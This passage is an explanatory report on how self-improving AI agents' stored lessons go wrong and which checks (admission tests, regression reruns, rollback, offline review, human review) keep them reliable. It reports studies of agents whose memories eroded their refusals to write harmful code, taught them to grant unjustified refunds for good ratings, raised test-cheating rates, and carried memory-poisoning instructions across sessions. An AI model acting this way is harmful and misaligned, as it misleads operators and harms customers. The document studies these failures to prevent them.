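That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Each success rate comes from 150 runs, so a difference of 1.7 points is only two or three runs. Round 3 was the best of five rounds, so some of the later drop could be chance. After the researchers deleted all the descendants, 5.6 points of the drop remained. This needs another explanation, such as conflicts between other skills or the amount of text in the agent's instructions. On 200 simpler command-line tasks, the agent still did better with the full store of 179 skills (65.5% success) than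 with the three hand-written ones (57.5%).

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested more directly whether keeping lessons does harm. Their agents wrote guidance for each task from records of earlier runs. One version of the system deleted the guidance after the task, and the other stored it for later use.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance deleted | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld (household tasks) | 54.7% | 26.7% |
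| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop (online shopping) | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing guidance lowered success in all four cases, and lowered it much more for Llama, the weaker model. This fits the bad-lesson formula, because a model that fails more often has more failures it can mistakenly learn from.

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons. They flagged a lesson if the success rate was at least five points lower on test tasks where the agent retrieved it than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons derived from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This pattern is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't establish the cause. As they acknowledge, the agent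 may retrieve the same group of lessons for difficult tasks, which could make both the original lessons and those derived from them look harmful.

The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates the paper's results. Across three models and three benchmarks, agents that retrieved stored lessons averaged 49.0%, below the 53.5% for agents that retrieved raw records but above the 40.6% for agents without memory.

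### How ordinary work can weaken safe behaviour

An agent can also learn a lesson that helps it finish tasks but makes it less careful about which tasks it should do, or how. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary software repairs for three rounds and summarise its strategies. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

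The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights didn't change. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references partly restored its refusals, which supports this explanation. But the study compared the learned memory with an empty one, so some of the effect might come from putting any long block of coding advice in the instructions, whether or not the agent had learned it.

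A simulated customer-service agent shows how one event can change later behaviour. The researchers tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds of conversation. Its safety stayed about the same until round 60, when it dropped sharply. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. The customer was effectively judging the agent's work, and approved a result that the company would have called a failure. This is one simulated history with a small test, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

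A larger test used 40 hand-written cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, followed by a request where the same shortcut would do harm. In one case, an agent that had learned to reassure patients suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of them took it. However, the researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary work produces such histories.

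Changes to the weights can have similar effects. When models trained themselves on coding problems they had generated, their safety scores declined gradually over 200 training steps, and no single event explained the decline.

Keeping only successful runs can hide danger. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents with memory, found that agents underestimate risks when their memories contain only good outcomes. For example, an agent whose memory contains profits from highly leveraged investments but no losses gives overly optimistic advice. Even if the judge never made a mistake, a method that works nine times out of ten and causes a disaster the tenth time would appear in such a memory only as a success.

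Some newer models still have these problems. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass the tests only by cheating. Notes from earlier, harmless interactions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5's, so the risk depends on the model.

### Lessons that go out of date

A lesson can be correct when an agent stores it and become wrong later, as happened in CL-Bench's database migration. Judging lessons more carefully before storing them can't prevent this.

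Outdated facts can accumulate quickly. If each stored fact has a 1% chance per week of becoming wrong, about 41% will be wrong after a year unless someone corrects them. Records of past success can make outdated facts harder to replace, because a note that helped on 50 tasks before a migration may look more trustworthy than a correct note written yesterday.

A change in the type of work seems easier to handle than a change in the facts. Xiong and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups and gave agents one group at a time. Agents that stored only correct runs usually did almost as well as they did when the tasks were mixed. Their old records were still true, even if they had become less relevant.

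Models are also poor at deciding which memories to remove. *DyadMem* (2026) tested 20 models on long-term memories about users. When the researchers supplied the right memories, the models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. But when the models had to update the memories, around 80% of the deletions they proposed were wrong. Facts about users differ from lessons about tasks, but an agent that cleans up its own memory has to make the same kind of decision about what to delete.

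Shortening a memory can remove the evidence needed to correct it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested memories that kept a wrong value but not its source. Four of eight models confidently gave the wrong value, while the others declined to answer. When those four had to fill in a required field, they entered the wrong value 72% to 100% of the time, but never did so with an empty memory.

This matters for agents because many of their tools have required fields. An agent with no record of a supplier's account number might ask for it, but one with an old number could enter it in the payment form and continue. When a tool let leading models pass the problem to someone else, they took the harmful action at most 7% of the time. Without that option, three of four took it, and only Claude Opus 4.8 refused.

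### Lessons applied too widely

Some lessons are correct but apply only in certain situations. A similarity search would rate "How many orders came from Norway?" and "How many customers in Norway placed orders?" as almost identical. Counting the rows for Norway in the orders table answers the first question but gives too high a number for the second if any customer ordered more than once.

In all three of their agents, Xiong and colleagues found stored records with requests very similar to the new one but outputs that were a poor guide to the new output. They call this "misaligned experience replay".

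Code can cause the same problem. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that searched customer data for a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used the tool on medical data, the tool failed to remove ages and postal codes that could help identify patients. Testing the tool on the customer data would not have revealed this failure.

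In a broader test, the agents did 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task gave the agent a reason to create a tool, and the second was a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. In some cases the tool had a vulnerability, and in others it was sound but the agent left out a necessary check. Some of these failures would probably have occurred even if the agent had written new code each time, so the figure can't be attributed to reuse alone.

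Agents can also apply a user's preference too broadly. In *The Memory Trap*, agents with memories of users who had been hurt by uncritical feedback gave correct proofs too little credit and invented flaws in sound arguments. A user who wants honest criticism would presumably also want to know when a proof is correct.

An average gain can hide this kind of harm. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) compared frozen versions of agents with versions that kept learning. Learning raised one agent's overall score by 3.46 points, but almost all the benefit came from one group of application tasks. Without that group, learning lowered the score by 1.68 points. The paper warns against reusing a data-processing procedure on an unrelated task just because both involve running code.

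Agents seem to be able to partly tell when a lesson would help. When Zhao and colleagues let agents choose whether to consult stored experience, they did so more often on demanding tasks and at steps where the model's next output was less certain. A harness that supplies lessons at every step also supplies them at steps the agent can already handle, where they help less and can still mislead it.

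### Stores shared by many agents

Huang and colleagues describe a growing trend towards skills that agents can share and carry from one system to another. Sharing saves agents from learning the same thing separately, but it can also spread a mistake to more agents and systems.

Suppose a company has 20 agents, and each has a 5% chance of writing a particular bad lesson in a given month. If each agent has its own memory store, an average of one agent has the lesson at the end of the month. If they share a store, there is a 64% chance that at least one agent writes the lesson (1 − 0.95^20) and all 20 can then retrieve it, so an average of about 13 agents are exposed. Their failures are also likely to happen around the same time, which could overwhelm the people who handle them.

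A shared store also has advantages, because twenty agents produce evidence about a bad lesson 20 times as fast as one, and a single correction reaches all of them. But this only helps if someone compares the results and traces failures back to the lesson. If every apparent success simply counts as support for the lesson, false support will also build up 20 times as fast.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists studies of memory errors and unsafe practices spreading between agents, including in a live setting. Attackers can also put harmful lessons into a memory store, which researchers call memory poisoning.

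Sharing lessons can also make it less useful to have one agent check another's work. If one bookshop agent counts the Norwegian orders and another checks the answer, the second may notice that the first left out some pages. But if both have read the same lesson about counting the rows on the screen, they may both give the same wrong answer, "seven".

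## What checking and repair can do for the error rate

When someone notices a failure, finds its cause and fixes it, later failures can become rarer. Software engineers call this reliability growth and have modelled it since the 1970s. Their models show what must happen for an agent's error rate to keep falling.

### Common errors go first

Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published one of the standard models in 1979. A program starts with a number of faults, a, and each has the same small chance, b, of causing a failure on any given task. Whenever a fault causes a failure, programmers remove it. The expected failure rate after n tasks is then

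failure rate = a × b × e^(−bn)

With 20 faults that each cause 1% of tasks to fail, the failure rate starts at 20%, drops to 7.4% after 100 tasks and reaches 0.13% after 500. The rate falls by the same percentage with every task, as it would if reductions in error strictly compounded.

The model assumes that someone notices every failure, that each repair lasts and that no repair adds a fault. It also assumes that all faults are equally common, which is unlikely for an agent. An agent's faults include missing facts, wrong rules and bad habits such as counting only the first page of results. Some come up every day and others once a year.

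Suppose instead that ten faults each strike 1% of tasks and a thousand others each strike 0.01%. For simplicity, no task meets two faults. The failure rate still starts at 20%, with half of it from each group. If one failure is enough to get a fault repaired for good, the rate falls as follows:

| Tasks completed | Failures from common faults | Failures from rare faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
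| 0 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| 500 | 0.07% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 20,000 | 0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

After 500 tasks, the common faults are almost gone, but the rare ones have hardly changed. Halving the failures caused by the rare faults takes about 6,900 tasks. Early results can therefore mislead an owner. If the owner saw the rate fall from 20% to 13.6% over the first 100 tasks and assumed it would keep falling by the same percentage every 100 tasks, they would expect 2.9% after 500 tasks, but the actual rate would be 9.6%.

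A general lesson can lower the error rate faster. For example, "look for a page count before counting rows" applies to orders, returns and customers. If the rare faults came in groups of ten, and one repair fixed a whole group, the total error rate would be 6.1% after 500 tasks and 0.07% after 5,000. But there are also more cases where a broad lesson could be wrongly applied.

### When repair is imperfect

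If people notice only some failures, repair takes longer. When they notice 30% of failures, each fault survives about 3.3 times as many tasks as it would if they noticed them all. Failures that nobody could notice and repairs that never take hold are worse, because the underlying faults stay forever.

A correct lesson can repair a fault only if the agent sees it at the right time. In Continual-ARC, one harness displayed the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. If the agent in the example had a correct lesson for every fault but saw it only that often, its failure rate would level off at about 15%.

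A repair can also add a new fault. If people notice the new fault the first time it causes a failure, they can repair it too, and it adds just that one failure. If nobody notices it, it keeps causing failures. The last two columns below cover the case in which some repairs add a fault that affects 1% of tasks and that nobody ever notices.

| Tasks completed | Perfect repair | 30% of failures noticed | 1 repair in 100 adds a hidden fault | 2 repairs in 100 add a hidden fault |
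|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 500 | 9.6% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| 5,000 | 6.1% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 14.1% |
| 20,000 | 1.4% | 5.5% | 10.1% | 18.8% |

If one repair in 100 is bad, the error rate stops falling at about 10%. Repairing a rare fault lowers the error rate by 0.01 percentage points, and a 1% chance of adding a fault that affects 1% of tasks raises it by the same amount on average. If two repairs in 100 are bad, the agent improves for a while and then loses nearly everything it gained. Early repairs are worth making even if some go wrong, because they remove common faults. Later repairs gain much less but can do just as much harm, so an experienced agent needs stricter checks than a new one.

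The model also leaves out chance failures and changes in the agent's environment. Software usually fails the same way each time it receives the same input, but an agent can fail by chance at a task it normally completes, leaving no specific fault to repair. The databases and websites an agent uses also change. If these changes add one new fault every 50 tasks, the failure rate will settle at 2% even with perfect repair, because each fault has to cause a failure before anyone notices it. Only a check that finds faults before they affect real work can bring the rate below that.

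### Testing a lesson before storing it

An admission test keeps a lesson out of memory until it passes a check that doesn't rely on the judgment of the model that wrote it. For code, this can mean running the program on examples with known answers. *RSI-Anything* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, names several systems built on this principle. Self-Improving Coding Agent and Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code and keep the changes that tests support, and Recuris validates its memory.

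The best evidence for admission tests comes from experiments by Xiong and colleagues on hospital records. Their agent succeeded about three times as often when it stored only runs that matched the known answer as when it stored every run. Explicit instructions to check may also help where no outside test exists. Lorica (2026) writes in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that older models sometimes had to be told to test their assumptions and save verified findings. More explicit instructions raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641.

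When a task has no answer key, a separate grader can check the work instead. Anthropic offers one called "outcomes" that compares an agent's work with a written rubric. The grader has its own context window, so the agent's reasoning can't influence it. In Anthropic's own tests, it raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. This gain came from letting the agent correct its work within a task, but a developer could also use the grades to decide which runs to learn from. Each check requires an extra model call, and a person has to spend time writing the rubric.

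A few tests can easily miss a flaw. A lesson that gives the wrong result on 10% of the tasks it applies to will pass three tests 73% of the time, but 30 tests only 4% of the time. By the bad-lesson formula, if an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and its judge accepts only 5% of failures, about 2% of its lessons will still be bad. If each of those lessons added a hidden fault like the ones above, admission tests alone would not stop the error rate from rising again.

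### Re-running old tasks

An admission test shows whether a lesson works on the tasks it was written for, but not whether it makes the agent fail other tasks. A developer can check for this with regression tests and reject the lesson if too many old tasks now fail.

*RSI-Env* (2026) describes a test environment for agents that modify themselves. In one case, an agent changed its harness and then trained its model on 48 examples it had assembled. Its score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, rose from 82% to 85% and then to 88%. But the paper also reports that gains on the target benchmark can come with worse performance elsewhere, which the target score alone would not show.

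A larger test set can reveal rarer faults. If a new fault affects 1% of tasks, a developer who reruns 100 old tasks has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 300 tasks, the chance is 95%. Reaching 95% for a fault that affects 0.01% of tasks would take about 30,000 tasks, so regression tests protect mainly against common faults.

Chance failures make the results harder to interpret. An agent that fails about one time in 16, like the best agents in the Princeton study, would fail about 19 of 300 old tasks even if the change did no harm. A new fault that breaks 1% of tasks would add only three failures. The developer can tell the two kinds apart with few extra runs by repeating each failed task twice. The three broken tasks will fail every time, while almost all the others will succeed at least once if their failures are independent.

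At 50 cents a run, testing one change on 300 tasks costs $150. The agent in the example needs about 400 repairs over its first 5,000 tasks, so testing each separately would cost about $60,000. Testing 20 changes at a time would cut that to about $3,000, but after a bad result the developer would have to find out which change caused it. Testing changes also used most of the learning tokens in three of the methods that Zhang, Li and Wang compared.

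### Google's Dream-RSI

A test would take much less effort if the agent didn't have to repeat old work. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, developed largely at Google, that tests new strategies against recorded work. It is for agents that search for better solutions to one difficult problem, such as making a piece of code run faster, and may make thousands of attempts.

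A short program called the exploration policy directs the search. It decides which earlier attempts to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop. The system improves this program in a loop:

1. The agent searches under the current policy. The system records every attempt and its score in a tree, with each attempt attached to the one it continued.
2. A second agent studies the records and rewrites the policy's code.
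3. The system replays each new version on all the recorded trees. When the policy chooses a branch, it sees the stored result at once, without running the agent.
4. Each version gets a higher score for reaching good solutions with few attempts, and for running attempts in parallel.
5. The version with the best average score directs the next real search.

The current policy is always among the candidates, so the chosen policy never scores lower than the current one on the recorded trees. It could still do worse on new searches, since a candidate may win because it happens to suit the old trees. Replaying more of them seems to help. On one task, the final solution scored 1.90 when the system replayed its whole history and 1.59 when it replayed only the latest round, though the whole-history version also made 786 attempts, compared with 430 for the other.

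Zheng and colleagues compared Dream-RSI with an otherwise identical system whose policy never changed. On two tasks in speeding up code for graphics chips, Dream-RSI reached about the same performance with 1.8 and 2.4 times fewer attempts. On two others, it found code that ran 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast on a similar budget. In a test of statistical software, it reduced the average running time on six datasets from 3,587 to 2,931 milliseconds and used 317 attempts instead of 550. But the improvement in running time came entirely from one large dataset, and the new code was slower on the other five. With a different model, the code was faster on five of the six.

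The most widely quoted figure, 162 times fewer attempts, comes from a comparison with another research system that used a different model, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the policy.

These results measure the best solution found and the resources used to find it, so they are closer to pass@k than to pass^k. Only one experiment measured how often an agent succeeds. Dream-RSI searched for a better harness for Claude Opus 4.8, and the success rate on 89 command-line tasks, each run twice, rose from 72.5% to 80.9%, or 15 more successes in 178 runs. It chose the harness using the same tasks, which tends to overstate the gain. The success rate is also an average over all runs, not the share of tasks completed both times.

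Replay is also hard to apply to most lessons. It works here because the policy only chooses among attempts the system has already recorded. If the bookshop agent learns to click through to page two, and no earlier run did, replay has no stored result to return. Replay also hides run-to-run variation, because it returns the same recorded result every time, whereas continuing the same attempt twice in a real search can produce different results.

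Past work was more useful to Dream-RSI as a test bed than as written guidance. When the researchers turned the history of one chip task into guidance for the next round, final performance was worse with both the changing policy and the fixed one.

### Deleting lessons with a poor record

Some harmful lessons will pass every test that a developer can practically run. The system can still track how often the agent succeeds when it uses each lesson, and delete the lessons with poor records. ACE's playbook has counters for this purpose. Counting adds almost no work, but collecting enough data to judge a lesson takes a long time.

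Suppose an agent normally succeeds on 80% of tasks and a bad lesson lowers this to 70%. If the system deletes any lesson that has three failures in its first ten uses, it will remove 62% of these bad lessons, but also 32% of harmless ones. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 110 uses. A lesson that applies to one task in 1,000 would need 110,000 tasks to be used that often, so deleting lessons based on their record can't do much about rare faults either.

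A lesson may also have a poor record because the tasks were difficult, as in the study by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou. A fairer method is to withhold the lesson on a random half of the tasks where it applies and compare the results, but the agent then does those tasks without a lesson that may be good.

The evidence that deletion repairs an agent is limited. When Shang and colleagues deleted eight harmful skills and everything derived from them, the agent regained about half of the 12.3 points it had lost. There is better evidence that never deleting anything does harm. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory. It also quotes a survey of 435 papers, which found that researchers focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than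 on "governing, recovering, or relinquishing it".

An agent that stores less has less to check. Anthropic had two models play the video game *Pokémon Red* for about 10,000 steps with a folder for notes, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026). Claude Sonnet 3.7 filled 413 files with almost a million characters and won one of the badges that mark progress in the game. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. It kept strategies and rules it would otherwise have lost, and left out facts it could read off the screen, such as how much money it had.

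Fable 5 is also a much stronger player, so the notes can't explain the whole difference. Thomas adds in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that these are single games described by the company that makes the models.

### Versions and rollback

Versioning means saving a copy of the memory store whenever it changes, so that someone can restore an earlier one. According to *Claude Managed Agents*, a set of technical notes, Anthropic's platform does this automatically, and nobody can alter a saved version. Text files take up little space, so storing the copies is cheap. Lorica thinks notes have an advantage over training because people can inspect, correct and roll back notes more easily than changes to a model's weights.

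Finding out when something went wrong is harder. If an agent's failure rate rises from 5% to 7%, the owner needs about 2,200 tasks before the change and 2,200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. By then the agent may have learned hundreds of other lessons, and a rollback would remove those too.

Restoring the version with the best score doesn't necessarily remove the fault. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote the faulty git skill in round 3, the most successful of the five. To remove it, they would have had to go back to round 2 and lose 111 later skills, most of which may have been sound. Deleting a bad lesson and the lessons derived from it loses less, but only works if the system has recorded which lessons led to which.

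Versions also help when several agents write to one store, because the agents can overwrite each other's work. Lorica reports that in one contract-analysis task, several agents edited the same table simultaneously, and 16 of the 57 facts needed for the task went missing. A rebuild that gave each contract its own page and quoted the terms word for word captured all 57.

A rollback restores only the agent's memory. If a wrong lesson has already led the agent to approve bad refunds, someone still has to deal with them.

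### Anthropic's offline review

The checks described so far mostly run after a failure or when a change is proposed. Anthropic's "dreaming", a scheduled review of past sessions, can run between tasks to correct notes, fill gaps in them, and choose a few to load at the start of every session.

The clearest example of a repair comes from another game of *Pokémon Red*. Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. It used the Pokémon Center, a building near the entrance, as a landmark, but its notes placed the building on the eastern side. So whenever Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain. Qubit reports that Claude dropped off the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town, and never reached Cerulean City on the far side.

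Anthropic then ran the review on the same notes. The model compared them with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the new note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

This repaired the fault itself, so it should prevent that error on every later trip. The repair depended on the log, because a model with only the notes would have had no evidence of where the building stood. But this is one note in one game, which Anthropic chose to illustrate the method, and it doesn't show how many wrong notes a review finds or how often it makes a correct one wrong.

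Anthropic also used dreaming to have agents running Claude Opus 5 write a wiki from about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought. According to IT之家, the model, using only the wiki, met 13% of the grading criteria on 25 test questions when the review covered 2 sessions and 48% when it covered 128.

| What the model could use | Grading criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
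| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original documents | 53% (54% according to IT之家) |
| Wiki and search together | 61% |

After 128 sessions, the wiki alone was still slightly worse than an ordinary search. The two together did better than either alone, and the wiki saved about 20,000 tokens per question. The documents contain about 420 million tokens, so if the agents had to read each one once to build the wiki, they would need to answer about 21,000 questions to save as many tokens as the reading used.

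The wiki seems most useful for questions that draw on several documents. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports that on such questions about company mergers, the model scored 87% with its wiki and 73% with direct search. The wiki gave no clear benefit on a task where searching for single documents was usually enough, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum.

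These are average scores on questions about fixed documents. They show that organising information can make answers more complete, but not whether the model would give the same answer twice.

Reviewing every note repeatedly would take a lot of work. Qubit reports that Anthropic's researchers recommend checking some notes more often, especially those that go out of date easily or that the model uses a lot. Notes that load at the start of every session need particular care because a mistake in them affects every later task.

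### Human review

People can check lessons before an agent uses them, as Every's engineers do when they decide which review findings to act on. Anthropic lets customers choose whether dreaming updates the memory store automatically or only after someone approves the changes.

Human review may be manageable if people review lessons instead of tasks. The agent in the example needs about 400 repairs in its first 5,000 tasks. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 34 hours, or 24 seconds per task. Suppose one repair in 100 would add a hidden fault and the reviewer catches 90% of these faults. The failure rate after 20,000 tasks would then be 2.2% instead of 10.1%.

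Reviewers may not catch that many. A rule such as "filter by country and count the rows" looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know that the table has several pages. In the earlier edition of SkillsBench, even human-written skills sometimes lowered scores. Reviewers would do better if they also saw the evidence for a lesson, though this takes longer.

Checks also need to cover what is already in the store. Shivam describes *Bad Memory*, a July 2026 study of Claude Code and Codex. It found that it was difficult to get the agents to save malicious instructions from outside content, but instructions already planted in a memory file could keep influencing later sessions.

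Automatic checks mostly count successes, but a human reviewer can reject a lesson because of how much damage it could do. For example, "Approve refunds under $500 without checking the order" might pass every test in the set and still be a rule that no company would want.

### Which checks make an agent more reliable

A check improves reliability only if its rule for accepting changes takes reliability into account. In the first section, agent B's lessons raised its success rate from 80% to 90% but made it occasionally fail tasks it had always completed. A developer who accepts any change that raises the average would keep those lessons. If the developer also re-ran the old tasks, they would see the agent fail about one in ten of the tasks it had always completed, and could reject the lessons.

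| Check | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|
| Admission test | The average success rate, by keeping out lessons that don't work |
| Re-running old tasks | Reliability, by protecting tasks the agent already does correctly |
| Deletion by record | The average, unless the record counts regressions separately |
| Rollback | Reliability, if regressions are what trigger it |
| Correcting notes from logs | Reliability, by removing errors that would otherwise recur |
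| Building a wiki | The average, by making information easier to find |
| Dream-RSI | The best result found and the cost of finding it |
| Human review | Either one, and also the severity of failures |

A developer who already runs each old task several times to measure average success can also calculate pass^k from the same runs, before and after a change. Requiring that pass^k doesn't fall would have kept agent B's lessons out, but it would also have meant giving up a ten-point rise in its success rate. That trade is probably worthwhile for a company that sends the tasks agent B can't do to a person, but it isn't for one that can check results automatically and retry.
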